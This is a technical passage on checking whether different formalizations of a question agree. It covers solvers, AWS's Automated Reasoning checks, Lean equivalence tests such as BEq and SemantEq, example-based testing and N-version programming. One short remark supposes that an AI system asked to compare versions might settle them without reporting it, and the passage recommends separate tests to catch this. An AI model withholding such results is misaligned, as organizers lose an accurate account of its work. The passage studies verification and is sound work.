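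Producing every version from the original text seems to work better than translating back. Singh and colleagues score methods by how well they rank correct formulas above incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Translating back scored 0.578, and a vote among five samples scored 0.863. The two scores come from different but related sets of formulas, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

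Clark and Katz's own tool instead derives the second formula from the original sentence, using a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand. The grammar lists the sentence's possible readings, and Z3 checks whether the model's formula matches any of them. The tool made no mistakes on a test set of 2,000 longer sentences with formulas, half of them altered, but the sentences were artificial. On another set, it reached no verdict for 22% of the correct formulas. It also accepts some readings that the grammar allows but few people would intend, such as taking "some A is not P" to mean that no A is P. Still, a grammar is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model, so it is a valuable second source of formulas when the sentences are simple enough.

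### Agreement as a measure of confidence

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a product that uses cross-checking to test a chatbot's answers against an organization's written rules. The product, Automated Reasoning checks, became generally available in August 2025. Language models first turn the rules into a formal policy with a list of variables, which the organization can inspect and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, several models separately translate the exchange into the policy's variables. A solver compares the translations and then checks the answer against the policy.

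AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* defines the confidence in a translation as the percentage of models that produced an equivalent translation. If the confidence is below a threshold the customer sets, the product labels the translation ambiguous and displays up to two competing translations, with scenarios where they differ.

The calculation is looser than the two-way check because a translation counts in favor of a claim if it implies the claim, even if the claim does not imply the translation. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) first described the system in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and An, Bayless and colleagues give the details in a fuller version of the same paper.

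Suppose a full-time employee of 18 months asks about parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. One model translates this as "if full-time and employed for 18 months, then eligible". A second model omits the 18 months and writes "if full-time, then eligible". The second claim implies the first, so both models support the first claim, but only the second model supports the second. A claim can therefore receive full confidence even when the translations are not equivalent.

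Bayless and colleagues report "soundness" above 99%. They use this word for the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals, so a system that never approved anything would score 100%. An and colleagues tested the product on 563 questions with answers, three times each, using policies that no human had corrected:

| | One translation | Three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | 317 (28.0%) | 169 (14.9%) |
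| Other answers approved, of 558 | 27 | 10 |
| Soundness | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 7.8% | 5.6% |

Requiring agreement cut wrongful approvals by 63%, but it also cut rightful ones by 47%. So disagreement was only a moderately good sign of an error, and an approval became only a little more trustworthy. An and colleagues accept the loss of rightful approvals because a wrongful approval can do real harm in a regulated industry, whereas an unapproved answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or on to a person.

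AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In An and colleagues' test, the product approved about one in seven correct responses. Its accuracy, meaning the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%, and only its soundness was 99%.

A mistake in the policy, like one in any shared vocabulary, can go undetected even when all the translations agree. An and colleagues studied this using an airline's refund policy, which is unclear on points such as whether passengers who flew after a five-hour delay can still claim a refund. After people spent several hours correcting the formal version, the number of wrong answers approved in 62 tests fell from two to none, and the number of correct answers approved rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. The test was small, and only about a third of its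 cases were new to the people making the corrections, but here checking the shared rules reduced approvals of wrong answers without the loss of correct approvals that came with requiring agreement.

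## Comparing versions in a proof assistant

Where a solver may never reach an answer, as with Goldbach's conjecture, people or AI systems can compare versions in a proof assistant.

### Proving each version from the other

The basic method for showing that two versions, P and Q, are equivalent is to prove each from the other. In Lean, the first file contains P as a theorem, with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in place of a proof. It also contains a complete proof of Q, which may use P. A second file reverses the roles. If Lean accepts both files, the versions are equivalent.

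Version A of Goldbach's conjecture covers every even n above 2, and version B covers 2k for every whole number k of at least 2. Writing n as 2k connects them:

- **B from A.** Take any k of at least 2. Then 2k is even and above 2, so by A it is a sum of two primes.
- **A from B.** Take any even n above 2 and write it as 2k. Since 2k is above 2, k is at least 2, so by B the number n is a sum of two primes.

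These proofs use no facts about primes, so they would still work if both versions had some other property in place of "is a sum of two primes".

Version E, which asks for two odd primes and starts above 4, takes slightly more work:

- **A from E.** Take any even n above 2. If n is 4, it equals 2 + 2. Otherwise n is above 4, and E supplies two odd primes that add up to it.
- **E from A.** Take any even n above 4. A supplies two primes that add up to it. If one of them were 2, the other would be n − 2, which is even. The only even prime is 2, so n would be 4, but n is above 4. Both primes are therefore odd.

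B and E don't need to be compared directly, because each is equivalent to A. These proofs don't require knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, but they guarantee that an answer to one of the three versions answers the other two.

### When the definitions differ

Suppose A's author uses Mathlib's definition of a prime, which is a number other than 1 that equals a product ab only when a or b is 1. B's author writes a new definition, under which a prime is a number above 1 that divides a product ab only when it divides a or b. Lean treats these as two unrelated properties, so the proofs above can no longer be combined.

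Someone first has to prove that a number has one property exactly when it has the other. This is true for whole numbers, and one direction is Euclid's lemma, a nontrivial theorem. Mathlib already contains a proof of the equivalence, so the person comparing the versions can use it to replace one definition with the other in B and then argue as before.

Even a failed attempt is useful, because it can show where the definitions differ. If B's author had forgotten "above 1", 0 and 1 would count as primes under B's definition but not under Mathlib's, and the proof would get stuck at exactly those two numbers. When versions rest on many layers of definitions, it makes sense to compare the lowest layers first, because a mismatch is much easier to understand there than in a finished statement.

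### Any two proved statements are equivalent

The plain method has a serious flaw, which *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with the statements "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Mathlib contains proofs of both. One can prove the second from the first by ignoring the first and citing Mathlib's theorem for the second, and the reverse direction works the same way. Lean correctly accepts both proofs, because a true statement follows from any assumption.

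Refuted statements have the same problem, because anything follows from a false assumption. Versions C and D contain different misreadings, but both are false, so Lean would accept a proof that they are equivalent.

Once somebody has settled a question, a bare proof of equivalence shows only that two versions are both true or both false. This undermines cross-checking. Agreement between separate authors is evidence because two people who misread a question in different ways would usually write statements that nobody can derive from each other. But many misreadings of a textbook theorem are also true, and every true misreading is equivalent to the correct version.

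As provers improve, provable equivalence becomes a weaker test of whether two formalizations mean the same thing. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Lean now accepts a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. A complete Lean proof of Fermat's theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026, made this possible without changing what either statement means.

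### Restricting the proof: BEq and BEq+

Researchers who train AI models to formalize mathematics ran into this problem early, because they grade a model's output by comparing it with a trusted formalization of the same theorem. To address it, they accept only certain proofs of equivalence. Their tests treat the two statements alike, so they also work when neither version is trusted.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, start from the idea that people call two statements equivalent when they can quickly see that they are. Their test, BEq, therefore looks for short proofs of equivalence made from simple steps. It extends Lean's definitional equality, under which two expressions are the same if unfolding definitions and computing turns one into the other. Definitional equality is too strict by itself. Because of the way Lean defines addition, it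 identifies n + 0 with n but not 0 + n with n.

To prove Q from P, BEq first runs a command that searches the library and the available assumptions for a fact that finishes the proof. If this fails, a language model attempts the proof using only eleven basic proof commands. Either way, the proof has to use P. In one example, both statements are about finite groups, but one assumes that the number of elements is even and the other assumes that it leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. BEq converts one assumption into the other and then applies P.

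In a test on 200 pairs labeled by experts, BEq recognized 51 of the 70 equivalent pairs and accepted none of the other 130. A majority vote among 16 answers from the language model DeepSeek-V2.5 recognized 60 of the equivalent pairs but also accepted 25 nonequivalent ones. Every variant of BEq that checked only one direction accepted at least 16 nonequivalent pairs.

The library search found 47 pairs, most of the total, without the language model. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) describes a later system for formalizing mathematics whose developers use only this search, to save computation.

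Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, removed the language model altogether. Their test, BEq+, runs on an ordinary processor and tries a fixed series of strategies to prove Q from P:

1. It runs the library search, but allows it to finish the proof only with P. Without this restriction, unrelated true theorems would count as equivalent.
2. It matches the conclusion of Q to that of P, then tries to derive P's assumptions from Q's.
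3. It establishes P's conclusion as an intermediate result, then tries to get from there to Q.

Poiroux and colleagues also published ProofNetVerif, a collection of 3,752 pairs based on undergraduate exercises. Each pair contains a reference formalization and a language model's version, which humans labeled as faithful to the exercise or not. BEq+ recognized 48.3% of the faithful versions, compared with 30.9% for the first strategy alone.

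The later strategies also reintroduce the flaw. Li and colleagues describe a pair of statements that BEq+ wrongly accepts as equivalent. The reference statement, an exercise from a textbook by Walter Rudin, is that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space can be enclosed in separate open sets that don't overlap. The other statement is only that two closed sets with no point in common are disjoint, which is true by definition.

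To derive the exercise from this trivial statement, BEq+ cites a Mathlib theorem that already covers the exercise, and never uses the trivial statement. In the other direction, it uses the exercise to obtain the neighborhoods and concludes from them that the sets are disjoint. Disjointness was already an assumption, so the proof didn't need the exercise.

Yu and colleagues tested BEq+ with a stronger prover. Of 2,236 ProofNetVerif pairs labeled "not equivalent", the standard BEq+ accepted 2, and a version that could also use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 16. With the stronger prover, BEq+ also recognized 68.9% of the 787 equivalent pairs, up from 60.7%, a gain of about 65 pairs. Wrong acceptances were still rare on these ordinary pairs. But Yu and colleagues also assembled 50 pairs of unrelated statements that are easy to prove, and BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of them.

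### Restricting the steps: SemantEq

Li and colleagues take a different approach. They first define which steps may lead from one statement to another, and only then let a prover look for such steps. Their relation, SemantEq, permits four kinds:

| Kind of step | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rearrangement | Reordering or regrouping the same parts by logic alone | "n is even and n > 2" becomes "n > 2 and n is even" |
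| Bridge rewriting | Replacing an expression by means of an equation or "if and only if" theorem in the library | "n is even" becomes "n = 2k for some k" |
| Change of variables | Adding a variable, or putting a particular expression in place of a general one | A statement about every n is applied to 2k |
| Structural weakening | Dropping one of several joined claims, adding an alternative or an assumption, or replacing a named object with "there is" | "p and q are odd primes" becomes "p and q are primes" |

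Mathlib's theorem that the two definitions of a prime coincide is a bridge in this sense. The definition assumes that such theorems change how a statement is expressed but not what it means. Li and colleagues admit that this assumption doesn't always hold in Mathlib.

Two statements count as equivalent if a chain of these steps leads from each to the other. A chain in only one direction is not enough, because the last two kinds of step can lose information. For example, a step can drop "odd", but no step simply puts it back.

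A problem from the 1996 USA Mathematical Olympiad, about the average of 90 terms that involve sines, shows how a chain works. One formalization adds up the terms and multiplies the total by 1/90, and another divides each term by 90 before adding. Multiplying by 1/90 is the same as dividing by 90, and dividing a sum is the same as dividing each term and then adding. Mathlib has both facts as equations, and rewriting with them turns one formalization into the other. The chain doesn't require proving what the average equals, which is the hard part of the problem.

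#### Auditing the proof

The definition also has a gap, because some bridges come with conditions, and someone who can prove those conditions from the library may be able to connect unrelated statements. Li and colleagues therefore also examine the *proof term*, the complete proof that Lean constructs from a person's or a model's commands and then passes to the kernel. The proof term shows exactly where the assumed statement is used, which is not always clear from the commands because a command can mention the statement without needing it.

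Their search program, which uses no language model, applies four audits:

- Before searching, it tests whether any part of Q that P doesn't assert is provable without P. If so, it refuses the pair. This catches "the square root of 2 is irrational, and 2 + 2 = 4" as a version of "the square root of 2 is irrational".
- It rejects a proof that relies on library theorems other than bridges, apart from a short list of harmless facts such as 0 ≤ 1.
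- It rejects a proof that derives a contradiction from the assumptions and then concludes Q because anything follows.
- It repeats the successful step with P removed, and rejects the proof if that step still works.

Li and colleagues ran the program and BEq+ on 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif. In the table, precision is the share of accepted pairs that are equivalent, and recall is the share of equivalent pairs that the test accepts.

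| Labels | Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | SemantEq search | 100% | 51.4% |
| As published | BEq+ | 96.6% | 48.8% |
| Revised | SemantEq search | 100% | 65.6% |
| Revised | BEq+ | 95.8% | 61.8% |

The published labels give a fairer comparison than the revised ones. In the revision, Li and colleagues changed 102 labels from "equivalent" to "not equivalent", and they reviewed 88 of these pairs because their own programs had failed to certify them. People made every final decision, but choosing pairs this way was bound to raise SemantEq's recall. With either set of labels, SemantEq improves only slightly on BEq+ for ordinary pairs.

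The difference between the two methods is much larger on difficult pairs. Li and colleagues assembled 100 non-equivalent pairs. BEq+ accepted 54 of them, and the SemantEq search accepted none. With all four audits switched off, the search accepted 35. The researchers chose the pairs to provoke errors and included all ten that BEq+ had wrongly accepted in the main test, so 54% is not an estimate of how often BEq+ errs in practice. BEq+ accepted all 18 pairs in which one statement was the other plus an extra claim. An extra claim was also the most common defect among the 102 relabeled pairs.

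#### Proofs written by a language model

A language model finds more proofs than a fixed search, including more empty ones. Li and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to prove both directions for 407 equivalent and 104 non-equivalent pairs. The model proved both directions for 43 of the non-equivalent pairs when the prompt asked for the shortest proof, and for 45 when it left the method open. In one proof, about the center of a product of two groups, the model extracts an object from the assumed statement, never uses it, and finishes by citing a Mathlib theorem.

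A second program then audited the model's proof terms and accepted none of the 104 pairs, which were the 102 relabeled pairs and two others. However, 88 of the 104 came up for review partly because this same audit had not certified them in both directions, so at most 16 could have shown the audit to be wrong.

When the prompt told the model to rely on the assumed statement in its proof, the audit certified 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs, compared with 266 for the search and 245 for BEq+. With an audit, a stronger prover can therefore recognize more equivalent pairs without the surge of wrong acceptances that would occur without one, although a fresh set of non-equivalent pairs is needed to test how well the audit rejects them.

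### What a failed search means

A failed search, like a solver's "unknown", leaves open whether the versions are equivalent. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how often a search fails on versions that probably agree. They used BEq to compare 40 formalizations of textbook statements, each confirmed by an expert, with other formalizations of the same statements, 183 pairs in all. Two language models had judged every formalization in these pairs faithful.

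BEq proved 113 of the pairs equivalent and left 70 unresolved. The 113 included all 46 pairs that differed only superficially, but only 67 of the other 137. In separate audits, human reviewers confirmed about 96% of the formalizations that both models had accepted, so most of the 70 unresolved pairs are probably equivalent too.

More computing time helps little. When Li and colleagues gave their search nearly nine times as much, it recognized only three more of the 407 equivalent pairs. The search is designed not to prove anything new, and the pairs it misses tend to need an object that neither statement mentions or a link missing from the library.

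Versions A and E show why a test of this kind rejects some genuine equivalences. To prove A from E, one has to treat n = 4 separately and write it as 2 + 2, because E only covers numbers above 4. SemantEq's audit requires every branch of a proof to use the assumed statement, so it should reject this proof. Under the audit's rules, 4 = 2 + 2 counts as an outside theorem that fills a gap between two different claims, just like Mathlib's theorem in the Rudin example. The only difference is that it is much easier to prove, which the rules don't take into account.

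With the best prompt, the audit failed to certify 77 of the 407 equivalent pairs. For 57 of these, the model had written a proof that Lean accepted but the audit rejected. Yu and colleagues' own test is stricter because it compares assumptions with assumptions and conclusions with conclusions, so it doesn't accept "if P then Q" and "if not Q then not P" as the same. Of the 787 pairs whose two statements fit a single English description, it classified almost a third as different and about a tenth as "inconclusive", its label for a failed search.

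Such strictness may suit the grading of translations, but it would raise too many false alarms in a cross-check, which aims to get the right answer to a question. If nobody has settled the question, an ordinary proof that A and E are equivalent is enough, because an answer to one also answers the other. If a strict test rejects the pair, it is best to treat that as a reason to read the proof.

### When a model judges the versions instead

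A language model asked whether each version is faithful can compare it with the original question, which a proof of equivalence never involves. But the model's verdicts can be inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade translations of 227 textbook statements by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In nine cases it gave different grades to two translations that Lean proved equivalent. In one case it gave 10 out of 10 to one translation and 2 to an essentially identical one.

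Most of the textbook statements are provable theorems, so a proof of equivalence is weak evidence here unless it transforms one translation into the other. The grades of 10 and 2 are harder to justify. Zhang and colleagues also had two other models, one with access to Lean, review the 54 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected. They found translation errors in only four, though one reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, was judging some of its own work. A judge weaker than the translators will mostly raise false alarms, and a proof of equivalence can help dismiss them.

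### Compare early and keep the proof

The simplest way to guard against empty proofs is to compare versions before anyone has proved or refuted them. While Goldbach's conjecture is open, an equivalence proof has to use E to derive A, because deriving A without E would prove the conjecture. No special audit is needed to confirm this.

Easier questions may not stay open long enough. A strong AI system asked only to compare two versions might settle both along the way without reporting it. The organizer should therefore also ask the system to prove or refute each version separately, with the same time limit. If it succeeds, an equivalence proof by that system is weak evidence that the versions express the same question until someone has audited the proof.

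Comparing early does not expose every addition. A version that reads "every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, and the square root of 2 is irrational" can be proved equivalent to A today, although the original question did not involve the square root of 2. Because the extra claim is true, it does not change a yes-or-no answer. But it suggests that the author misunderstood something, and a reader of the equivalence proof will notice a part that does not use A.

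The organizer should keep the proof as well as the verdict, so that anyone can delete the version the proof assumes and see whether the proof is easy to repair without it. If it is, the proof doesn't show whether the versions match. The record should also include both Lean files, the date, and the versions of Lean and Mathlib, because a later release of Mathlib may contain a theorem that makes the equivalence trivial.

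When the question was settled long before anyone formalized it, the organizer can use an audit such as SemantEq's, or sometimes a more general proof. A and B can be proved equivalent whatever property replaces "is a sum of two primes". Such a proof will remain informative after somebody settles Goldbach's conjecture, because it cannot use any fact about primes. A and E cannot be proved equivalent in this general way. The proof of their equivalence depends on the facts that 4 is 2 + 2 and that 2 is the only even prime. A questioner who reads it will learn that E leaves out 4 and can say whether that matters.

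## Comparing versions on examples

People can try the versions on concrete cases even when nobody can prove that they are equivalent or that they differ, because the solver returns "unknown" or every attempt at a proof fails. They can also do this when the versions are in languages that no single tool can read. Concrete cases also help a questioner who can't read formulas, and so can't judge a proof, but can usually answer a question about a particular number.

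Examples are particularly convenient when the versions are in different languages. Someone can run a Lean version and a Python program on the same cases and compare the answers without translating either one.

### Filling in the variable

Version A of Goldbach's conjecture makes a single claim about all numbers, so it can't be tested on individual numbers such as 4 or 10. Logicians call such a statement closed. Evaluating it gives only a single truth value, which nobody knows for A. Knowing it would not help much to compare A with another version, since any two true statements have the same truth value.

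The comparison therefore has to use the condition inside the quantifier, the part after "for every n". In A, this is "if n is even and above 2, then n is a sum of two primes". Once a number replaces n, anyone can check whether the condition is true.

An "if … then" condition counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so A's condition is true for 2 by default. It helps to record such cases separately, as "not covered":

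| n | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | not covered | not covered | fails | not covered | not covered |
| 3 | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| 4 | holds | holds | holds | fails | not covered |
| 6 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |

In the table, n = 2 separates C from A, and n = 4 separates D from A. E leaves out 4, which A includes. This doesn't separate E from A, because E's condition is true by default at 4, but the questioner may want to know about the omission.

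B is stated in terms of 2k, so its entry for n = 4 comes from k = 2. Someone who sets n = 4 in A and k = 4 in B compares a claim about 4 with a claim about 8.

For some questions, a case has to be a whole situation. If a teacher asks whether every student passed the same exam, one case is that Ana passed only algebra and Ben passed only logic. Some conditions can't be fully checked even for one case. For a given n, a search can confirm that "there are two primes above n that differ by 2" but can never refute it. People can still test the definitions inside such a condition, for example by asking whether 2 and 3 count as a pair.

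### Choosing the cases

C and D each go wrong at a single number, so it matters more which cases people try than how many. Some kinds of case are worth trying every time:

- **The smallest and emptiest cases**, such as 0, 1 or a list with no elements. Zero exposes the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem.
- **Boundaries**, where a rule starts or stops applying, such as 33 and 40 degrees for the dialysis machine.
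- **Cases just outside a hypothesis.** A applies to numbers that are even and above 2. The number 2 breaks only the second requirement, and 3 breaks only the first. If an author forgot "even", the version would fail at 3.
- **Special arrangements.** The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had to decide whether three radar points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one chosen point is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these possibilities. Trying a line with each of the three points in the middle would have exposed the mistake.

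Random cases can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to look for, but they easily miss those that affect only a small range of inputs. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes maps of the inputs on which two of the faulty radar programs failed. Knight and Paul Ammann made the maps by varying two coordinates and keeping the rest fixed. They mapped one fault's region with test points 0.2 apart and the other's with points a millionth apart, although the coordinates ranged from −40 to 40. Inside each region the program failed at every point tested, so a single case there would be enough to reveal the fault, but a case just outside would not reveal it.

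### Searching for a separating example

When a solver finds that two formulas differ, it supplies a separating example. For more complicated specifications, someone may have to design the search.

*Automatically Comparing Memory Consistency Models* (Wickerson, Batty and colleagues, 2017) compares memory models on examples. A memory model is a set of rules that determine which values a program can read from memory shared by several threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time.

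Wickerson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program of four instructions, in which x and y both start at 0. One thread sets x to 1 and then reads y, while the other sets y to 1 and then reads x. Under the simplest memory model, sequential consistency, the result must be the same as if the instructions had run one at a time, in an order that preserves the sequence within each thread. The last instruction to run is then a read that follows both writes, so at least one thread reads 1. The model for x86 processors also allows both threads to read 0, because a processor may hold a write in a buffer while it carries out the next read. The program and the outcome "both read 0" therefore distinguish the two models.

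Finding such examples automatically is hard, because a model forbids an outcome only if no permitted run of the program can produce it. A direct search over programs proved impractical, so Wickerson and colleagues search for a single run instead:

1. A solver looks for a run that one model forbids and the other allows.
2. Extra conditions on the run are meant to ensure that the program cannot reach the same outcome in some other, permitted way.
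3. An algorithm turns the run into a short program with a stated outcome.
4. A simulator goes through every possible run of that program, to confirm that the outcome really is forbidden.

They applied this to a proposal to tighten part of the memory model of the C language. The researchers who proposed the change had illustrated its effect with an example of 10 events, such as reads and writes, at four memory locations. The search found one with 6 events at two locations, which is much easier to follow.

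A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. This search covers only runs up to a chosen size, and the conditions in step 2 may exclude some genuine examples. For another proposed change to C, the search found an example with 12 events, so a search limited to 10 might have found nothing. In *Generating Litmus Tests for Contrasting Memory Consistency Models*, Mador-Haim, Alur and Martin generate every program up to a size limit, which leaves larger programs untested.

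Checking examples can sometimes prove that two versions are equivalent, if a theorem limits which examples are needed. *Litmus Tests for Comparing Memory Consistency Models* proves such a theorem for a class that includes most known hardware memory models. If two models in this class differ, they differ on some program with two threads and at most six memory accesses. So if an exhaustive search of those programs finds no difference, the two models are equivalent.

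The same combination of proof and examples works for Goldbach's conjecture. The five versions provably agree on every number above 4, so checking the few remaining numbers completes the comparison.

### What agreement on random cases proves

Suppose two versions disagree on a share d of all cases, and someone tries n cases at random. The chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − d)ⁿ, which is about 5% when d is 3/n. So if n random cases reveal no disagreement, then with 95% confidence the versions disagree on at most about 3/n of all cases.

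With 300 tests, the limit is 1%. Detecting rare differences takes far more tests. Knight calculated that a 95% chance of seeing a fault that causes one failure in a million requires 2,995,730 tests.

Knight and Leveson accepted a program into their experiment only after it passed 200 random tests. One accepted program later failed 9,656 of a million tests. A program with that failure rate passes 200 random tests about 14% of the time, since 0.990344²⁰⁰ is about 0.14. This is consistent with the 3/n rule, which limits the failure rate only to about 1.5% after 200 tests.

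The limit also applies only to the distribution that the tests came from. A and C disagree on just one whole number from 1 to a million, so 200 tests drawn at random from that range have about a 0.02% chance of including it. The same number of tests drawn from 1 to 20 will almost certainly include it, though trying every number is simpler for a range that small.

A low rate of disagreement may be good enough for a program that runs millions of times and can tolerate an occasional failure. It gives little assurance when the question is whether something is true of every number, because a single exception changes the answer, just as the number 2 alone makes C false.

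### Answers supplied beforehand

Versions that share an error won't disagree about it on any case, so the organizer needs answers that don't come from the versions. The questioner can provide them by writing down some cases, with the right answers, before seeing any version. Otherwise, a questioner who has seen five versions agree may be tempted to go along with them.

In the earlier example, the shared vocabulary counts 1 as a prime, which makes all five versions of Goldbach's conjecture equivalent. The questioner's list might include "Is 2 a sum of two primes? No." This exposes the error, because the faulty definition allows 2 = 1 + 1. But it works only if someone tests "is a sum of two primes" separately, since Version A as a whole doesn't cover 2, and its condition is true for 4 under either definition. The list should therefore test the definitions as well as the whole condition.

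The organizer must also decide whether to show the authors these answers. Knight and Leveson gave every programmer 15 sets of inputs with the expected outputs, to help with debugging. A few examples can likewise make a brief clearer, but authors will make their versions fit any answers they have seen, so the organizer should hold back other examples for testing. Knight and Leveson used a different set of 200 acceptance tests for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the shared faults they wanted to study. A cross-check, however, is meant to filter out shared errors, so the organizer should test every version on the same held-back examples.

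Known answers can be wrong. Bishop reports that the three reactor programs written in England, Norway and Finland were thought to be perfect until a later project found a shared fault caused by an incorrect acceptance test. Knight points out that a hand calculation is one more version and can also contain errors. Sometimes the questioner can't work out the exact answer but can recognize an absurd one. Knight compares this to testing flight software on a simulator, which reveals a wrong output only if the aircraft visibly flies wrong.

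### Can agreement replace known answers?

Working out the correct answer for each test is slow, and some early users of N-version programming argued this step was unnecessary. Ramamoorthy and colleagues made this argument for their nuclear safety programs, and the developers of an automatic landing system said its two programs had served as ideal "monitors" for each other. Two separately written programs seemed unlikely to contain the same fault, so engineers could run a huge number of tests, look into the disagreements and assume all the other results were right.

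Knight and Susan Brilliant calculated how many more tests it takes to find a fault by comparing two programs' outputs than by checking them against known answers. Suppose a fault makes one program fail with probability p on each test, and the other program produces the same wrong output in a share r of those failures. A tester who knows the answers notices every failure and needs 1/p tests on average to find the fault. A tester who only compares the programs misses the matching failures, so the chance of noticing the fault on each test falls to p(1 − r), and the tester needs 1/(1 − r) times as many tests on average.

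That is the worst case. The tester may first discover the other program's fault, from cases where only that program fails. Once somebody has fixed it, the failures it was hiding become visible. If the two faults are equally likely to show up separately, the tester needs (2 − r)/(2 − 2r) times as many tests as someone with known answers:

| Share of failures that match (r) | Worst case | Faults equally likely to show up |
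|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 5.5 times |
| 0.98 | 50 times | 25.5 times |
| 1 | never found | never found |

Knight and Brilliant conclude that comparing versions is almost as good as checking against known answers unless r is very close to 1. Since a computer can easily run fifty times as many tests, this is a reasonable defense of the old argument in the case of programs.

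Some of the faults that Knight and Leveson found follow this pattern. Two programs mishandled three points on a line. One failed on 231 tests because of this, and the other failed on 37 of the same tests. Comparing the two programs would have exposed the first one's fault on the other 194. Once that fault was repaired, comparing them again would have exposed the second one's fault. Four programs compared cosines instead of angles. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight tests.

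The results that Bishop reviews are more mixed. Comparison found 31 of 33 faults when researchers repeated the reactor project, 18 of 27 in the radar programs and 123 of 270 in another experiment. For the two lower rates, a fault counted as found only if a majority vote revealed it, so it did not count if two wrong programs outvoted a correct one. In the reactor project, the researchers examined all three programs after any disagreement, which is also the better practice for a cross-check. Even 31 of 33 may overstate how well comparison works, because the total can include only faults that somebody eventually found.

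Shared mistakes are harder to detect in formalizations than in programs. Two programmers who make the same mistake often build different algorithms around it, so their programs fail on different inputs. A formalization leaves much less room for such differences. If two authors both start Goldbach's conjecture at 2, their conditions are wrong on exactly the same case and in the same way, so r is 1 and no number of comparisons will reveal the mistake. Agreement can therefore substitute for known answers when authors make different slips, but not when they share a misreading. A few answers from the questioner about points the text leaves open would do more to catch shared misreadings than a million random comparisons.

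### Disagreements in which no version is wrong

Some questions have several right answers. Bishop gives the example of a railway control system that must stop one of two trains to let the other pass. Either choice is acceptable, so two programs can disagree without either being faulty. If a question asks for two primes that add up to 10, one version may produce 3 + 7 and another 5 + 5. Checking whether each version accepts the other's answer is better than checking whether the answers are identical.

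Rounding causes a subtler kind of disagreement. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson described it in 1989 as the consistent comparison problem, and *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a textbook chapter on fault-tolerant software, works through their example. Three correct programs calculate the same quantity, but in different ways, so rounding makes their results differ very slightly. With some invented numbers, it might go like this:

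1. The programs must compare the quantity with 40. One has 40.0001 and the others have 39.9999 and 39.9998, so the first program follows a different branch from the other two.
2. The remaining two calculate a further quantity and compare it with 10. One has 10.0001 and the other 9.9999, so they separate as well.

The three final outputs may be completely different even though each is acceptable.

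Two close values can still differ if the programs round them before comparing. For example, 39.4999 rounds to 39, while 39.5001 rounds to 40. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson proved that no method of adjusting each value separately can always give close values the same result, unless it gives every value the same result. With whole numbers, for instance, if neighbors always get the same result, then 1 gets the same result as 2, 2 gets the same result as 3, and so on through all the numbers.

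They suggest that each program should signal when a value was so close to a threshold that its decision is doubtful, and that the system should then ignore that program's output in the vote. This can work for a controller that will receive new readings a moment later. A cross-check should keep such cases, because "above 33" and "at least 33" differ only at 33, and discarding disagreements near the threshold would discard the evidence of a real misreading.

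Exact arithmetic can be practical for comparing versions, because the comparison usually isn't urgent and solvers and proof assistants can work with exact fractions. The chapter calls it impractical only as a way to avoid rounding errors in the first place. If a disagreement near a threshold disappears when someone repeats the calculation exactly, rounding caused it. If it remains, the versions treat the boundary differently, and the questioner should see the case.

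## Settling disagreements between versions

When a separating example turns up, someone has to find out why the versions differ and which, if either, matches the intended question. A few short questions usually settle this, provided the organizer sorts the versions first.

### Grouping and ordering the versions

The organizer first groups equivalent versions. If P is equivalent to Q and Q to R, then P is equivalent to R, so the organizer only has to compare each new version with one member of each group. If a comparison ends in "unknown", the new version should stay outside that group, with a note that their equivalence is unresolved.

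The next step is to order the versions by strength. For Goldbach's conjecture, the order has to come from the conditions for each number, because C and D are both false as whole statements and would imply everything. Compared this way, A, B and E form one group. C is stronger than that group because of its extra claim about 2, and D is stronger because of its claim about 4. Neither C nor D implies the other.

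The organizer then needs a separating example, as small as possible, for each pair of groups. One example often separates several pairs. The number 2 separates C from both other groups, and 4 separates D from both others, so these two examples cover all three pairs. If the groups form a chain from strongest to weakest, one example per link is enough, because an example that separates two neighbors also separates every group above that link from every group below it.

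### Finding the cause

Versions can disagree because the comparison is flawed, their definitions differ, an author made a mistake, or the question is ambiguous. The organizer can check the comparison and the definitions without involving anyone else, so it makes sense to start there.

Someone should work through the separating example by hand in both versions to rule out a flaw in the comparison. If there is no example, only a failed attempt to prove equivalence, the versions may not disagree. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, had language models formalize programming tasks in two specially built notations and used a solver to look for equivalent pairs. In about 68 of the failures they analyzed, both notations produced valid formalizations but no pair matched. In 38 of those, the solver left at least one comparison undecided,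 mostly because it ran out of time.

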